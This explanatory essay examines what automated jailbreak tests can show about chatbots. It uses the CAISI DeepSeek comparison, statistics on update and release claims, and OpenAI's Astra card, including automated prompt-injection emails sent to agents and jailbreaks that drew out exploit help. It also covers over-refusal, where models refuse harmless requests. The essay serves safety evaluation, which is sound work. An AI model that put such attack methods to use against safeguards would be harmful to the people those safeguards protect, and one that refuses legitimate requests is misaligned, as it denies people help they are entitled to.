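An automated test produces a log of prompts, replies and verdicts. People use these logs to argue that a chatbot can be made to fail, that it is safer than another, that an update made it safer, or that it is safe enough to release. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing what happened in a test, inferring what would happen elsewhere, and judging safety. The log provides only the description, and the four claims need different amounts of inference and judgement beyond it.

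### This chatbot can be made to fail

1. The chatbot's safeguards are meant to refuse a request, and it does refuse when someone asks plainly.
2. An attack got the chatbot to answer the request.
3. The answer fulfils the request.

Therefore, the chatbot can be made to fail.

Automated tests are good at finding attacks that get an answer. Wei and colleagues gave several methods the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B. Their generator found 47 failures, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter, an existing generator, 18 for a set of attack templates and 12 for human experts.

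Checking whether the answer fulfils the request is harder to automate. The detector that Wei and colleagues used was right 89% of the time, and even a much better one would make many mistakes in a large test. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 prohibited requests. In 200,000 failed attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would report about 200 successes that never happened. A person therefore has to read a flagged reply before anyone relies on it. This is manageable because the claim needs only one real success.

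Finding a specific jailbreak is useful even if everyone expected one to exist, because it shows engineers what to fix. In its Astra card, OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built with deep learning, the method behind all current chatbots. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits while its safeguards were running, and the company added protections against them.

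### This chatbot is safer than that one

1. Attacks succeeded less often on chatbot A than on chatbot B.
2. The attacker's conditions were the same for both, and the judge was equally reliable on both.
3. The attacks and goals represent the danger that matters.

Therefore, chatbot A is safer than chatbot B.

A carefully designed test can measure the difference in jailbreak success rates between two chatbots under equal conditions, but it can't determine which danger matters more. A parent worried about self-harm and a government worried about biological weapons could reasonably rank the same two chatbots differently.

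A US government comparison from 2025 shows how much jailbreak results depend on the test conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. With public jailbreak prompts, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests and the US models in 5% to 12%.

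CAISI used the same public prompts on both groups. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models to resist those prompts. If so, a generator that wrote new prompts for each model might find a smaller gap between the groups. In the MasterKey study, Bard and Bing Chat resisted nearly all known prompts, but about 14% of the rewritten prompts worked on them.

The query budget matters because the percentages don't show how many attempts CAISI made against each model. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, 24 independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Unequal budgets could therefore create the whole gap, but only if CAISI made far more attempts against DeepSeek, which would be unusual in a comparison.

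Judging errors are also unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose the true success rate were 50% for both DeepSeek's models and the US models. To report 95% for DeepSeek, the judge would have to count at least 90% of the failed attacks as successes. To report 12% for the US models, it would have to miss at least 76% of the successes. Ordinary judging errors could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to reverse the ranking.

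The biggest doubt is which layer of the service CAISI tested. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models locally from their weights (the files that contain a model's parameters) rather than through the developers' APIs. That is very unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. DeepSeek does publish weights, and NIST says that CAISI ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 on cloud computers in a later evaluation. Such a test leaves out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own chatbot. In 2025, CAISI may therefore have compared models without filters to models with them.

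OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, so CAISI could run that model the same way as DeepSeek's. If the 5% to 12% range includes gpt-oss, filters cannot explain most of the gap for that model.

A comparison can meet these requirements even if the chatbots didn't face identical conditions, because moderate differences may not explain a large gap, and a tester can narrow the claim to fit the evidence. The CAISI figures are good evidence that DeepSeek's models were much easier to break with public jailbreaks in 2025, which matters to a company that plans to download one and run it without extra filters. The figures are weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own chatbot, and they don't support the US Commerce Secretary's broad statement in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates".

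Using the same attacks on two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used four families of attack on both models, but in the deployed service, requests that Fable 5's filters block go to Opus 4.8. A test of that service that recorded only the final answers would count some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

### This update made the chatbot safer

1. Attacks succeeded less often after the update than before it.
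2. The update caused the fall.
3. The fall extends to attackers who adapt to the update.

Therefore, the update made the chatbot safer.

Testing the same goals before and after an update gives paired data, which can detect smaller changes than two separate samples. In an invented example, a tester tries 200 goals on both versions:

| | Attack succeeds after | Attack fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded before | 50 | 30 |
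| Attack failed before | 10 | 110 |

The success rate fell from 40% (80 goals) to 30% (60 goals). To check whether chance could explain the fall, the tester can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 160 goals with the same result both times. If the update made no difference, each of the other 40 goals would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the tester would expect about 20 of each. With b = 30 goals that succeeded only before the update and c = 10 that succeeded only after it,

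χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19²/40 ≈ 9.03.

Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which allows for goals being counted in whole numbers. Without a real change, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value above 9.03 about 0.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 4 to 16 percentage points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would have widened it to about 1 to 19.

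The 9.03 is strong evidence that something changed, but it is the same whether the tester replayed the old prompts or generated new ones. If the tester replayed the old prompts, the provider may simply have blocked them, as OpenAI appears to have done with well-known jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 in 2023. If the tester ran the generator again on the new version, with the same attacker model, judge and query budget, the fall shows that the generator has become less effective.

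If the tester replays only prompts that worked before, the success rate can fall even when the chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose each prompt works half the time, and the tester keeps only those that succeeded on the first try. Replaying them on the same version would give a success rate of about 50%, down from 100%.

Regenerated attacks avoid that problem but can violate the assumption in McNemar's test that the goals are independent. A generator may find a good trick early in one run and reuse it on dozens of goals, then fail to find it in the next run. The results for all those goals would change together, and the test would count one chance discovery as many independent pieces of evidence. Running the generator several times on each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

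Testers can more easily establish why a jailbreak success rate fell when they control what changed. Anthropic compared Claude with and without its first Constitutional Classifiers, so the classifiers were the obvious explanation for the drop from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic treated resistance to universal jailbreaks as a separate question, and says only that the classifiers "came close" to preventing them.

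A provider could argue that regenerated attacks are too harsh a standard because most people who misuse a chatbot copy prompts from the internet. If so, a fixed set of prompts is the better test, and the provider can fairly claim that the update reduced everyday misuse. That claim would not cover people who adapt their attacks, who may be few but include some of the most dangerous.

### This chatbot is safe enough to release

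1. An attacker with a realistic budget has at most a certain chance of a successful jailbreak.
2. Given that chance and the other protections, the probability of serious harm is at most a certain amount.
3. That probability is acceptable.

Therefore, the chatbot is safe enough to release.

An automated test can help estimate the chance of a jailbreak. It cannot say what probability of harm is acceptable. Abbas and colleagues propose that developers set a maximum probability for each kind of critical failure and judge the whole deployed system against it:

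pₖ ≤ εₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that a request leads to failure k and εₖ is the highest probability the developer will tolerate. They treat this as a fixed limit, so a very useful chatbot that exceeds it still fails. Someone has to choose εₖ, and no number of attacks will reveal the right value.

Even the estimate is difficult when attacks rarely work. Suppose a generator makes 300 independent attempts and all fail. The highest success probability p that is compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

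(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once. To show at the same confidence level that such an attacker had at most a 5% chance, the tester would need about 58,400 attempts without a success.

These calculations assume that:

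- every attempt has the same chance of success, and no attempt affects another
- the judge never misses a success
- the service stays the same throughout the test and afterwards
- real attackers are no better than the generator

Each assumption can fail. If the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 goals, and every goal either always worked or never did, the evidence would amount to only 30 attempts, and the upper limit would be success on 9.5% of goals. If the judge caught only 80% of real successes, the limit on 300 independent attempts would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the thousandth attempt than on the first.

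In the Astra card, OpenAI reports a test in which all 2,638 attempts failed, although it involved prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The targets were "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle tasks such as email. A generator wrote malicious emails and revised them after each failure. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.11% per attempt. But they formed 100 chains, each of which refined a single email. Treating each chain as one trial gives a limit of about 3% per chain.

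The same reasoning applies to time spent red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 1,700 hours of red teaming that produced no universal jailbreak. If people find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, that rate could still be as high as one per 570 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten people could put in that much work in less than two weeks. The system did better than any other in the paper, but that does not establish that it is safe enough.

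A test that finds no jailbreaks can still count in a release decision, even though no finite test can rule them out, because the decision requires low risk, not proof. Providers can also reduce the risk in ways that the test leaves out. If a provider closed each account after 20 attempts, an attacker with one account and a 1% chance per attempt would succeed only about 18% of the time. The provider would also have to stop the attacker from opening new accounts, because 50 accounts would allow 1,000 attempts.

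A single success may also be too little to cause serious harm. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. A jailbreak success rate cannot confirm this, because it is a claim about biology and how attackers work. Needing several successes also offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 97% chance of producing at least five successes.

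Nor does one successful jailbreak always rule out release, because some jailbreaks give an attacker nothing beyond existing tools.

### A test plan for a changing service

To support any of these claims about a deployed chatbot, a tester has to allow for changes during and between tests. An outsider with ordinary access can do that with the following plan.

1. Record the date, the full version name, the interface, the type of account and the settings for every attempt, and save the reply. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish a central list of which dated snapshot each general model name currently refers to. They also point out that fixing the randomness settings reduces variation within a snapshot but does not guarantee that the provider will keep serving that snapshot. Sending the same harmless questions every day can help reveal a change in the middle of a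 test.

2. Run a fixed prompt set and regenerated attacks side by side on the same goals, and send the plain requests too. Keep the attacker model, judge and query budget the same in every round.

3. Retest an old snapshot as a control. If its success rate also falls, the new model is not the only cause. Include an open model on the tester's own computer as a second control, because no provider can change it. Suppose the success rate falls by 10 points on the new version, 6 on the old snapshot and none on the open model. About 6 of the 10 points then probably come from something the two commercial versions share, such as a filter, and the other 4 from the new model. If the open model's rate fell too, the tester would suspect the generator or the judge.

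4. Hold some attacks back from the provider. Since a prompt stays secret only until its first use, the tester can set aside a fresh group for each round and send it to the old snapshot and the new version in the same week.

5. Audit the judge separately for each target. People should label a random sample of replies without knowing which version produced them. The sample has to include replies that the judge rejected, or the audit will not find the successes it missed. With 100 labelled replies of each kind, the margin of error on an error rate is at most about 10 percentage points.

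6. Measure over-refusal with harmless requests on the same subjects. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, did this for OpenAI. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The fixed and regenerated attacks are most useful when the tester reads them together:

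| Fixed prompts | Regenerated attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work less often | Work less often | The service has become more resistant to both copied prompts and this generator |
| Work less often | Work as often as before | The provider blocked known prompts but left the weakness |
| Work as often as before | Work less often | The change disrupts this generator's method, or the generator had an unlucky run |
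| Work as often as before | Work as often as before | The change did not affect these attacks, or the sample was too small to detect it |

The plan has practical limits. A provider may retire the old snapshot or suspend the tester's account, and several providers' terms restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for public-interest testing. The plan also can't determine what level of risk is acceptable, so it only partly supports the release claim.

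### What developers report

OpenAI used several kinds of automated jailbreak test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and they support different claims.

The first is a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI sent them to each model without the filters it uses in production and reports how often the model refused to help:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
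|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

OpenAI uses these results to make a version of the update claim, that Astra is more robust than its predecessors. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, and those for Sol and Astra don't overlap in any row. But the intervals account only for chance variation, not for the choice of prompts, which favoured the new model. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it expected low scores from the older models because the prompts were designed to beat them. In a post two days earlier, OpenAI gave the cybersecurity figures of 91.5% and 59% without that explanation.

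To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not contributed to the training data. This is a useful precaution, but the table combines both halves, so readers cannot compare Astra's scores on familiar and unfamiliar attackers. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, OpenAI warns that some of the gains may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

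In the second kind of test, which is closer to a regenerated attack, automated attackers held conversations with each model and changed their strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI counted a model as successful over n attempts only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that were quite different from those in its training. This result is better evidence for the update claim than the results on fixed prompts, although this test also leaves out the production filters.

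OpenAI then tested Astra together with its safeguards. Replaying known jailbreaks revealed no significant loss of protection. Searches for new jailbreaks found some that worked, which supports the claim that the chatbot could be made to fail. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. The testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, which should make jailbreaks easier for them to find than for an outsider.

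Four private companies also attacked the protected system, using both people and software, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit and leave the model able to perform the task well. This standard is sensible for estimating danger, but the companies may still have got prohibited answers from jailbreaks that didn't meet it.

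Besides these tests, OpenAI's argument for release relies on monitoring, account restrictions and limits on who can use the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership made their decision using an internal report that contains more detail than the public card. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not state a maximum acceptable chance of a successful attack, so outsiders have no stated limit against which to check the release claim.

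Comparing results between system cards is harder still. OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and test data change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Even within the Astra card, the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company updated its multi-turn safety tests to keep up with new threats, and that Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6. After such an update, the developer has to run the old model through the new test before anyone can tell whether a change in scores comes from the chatbot or the test.
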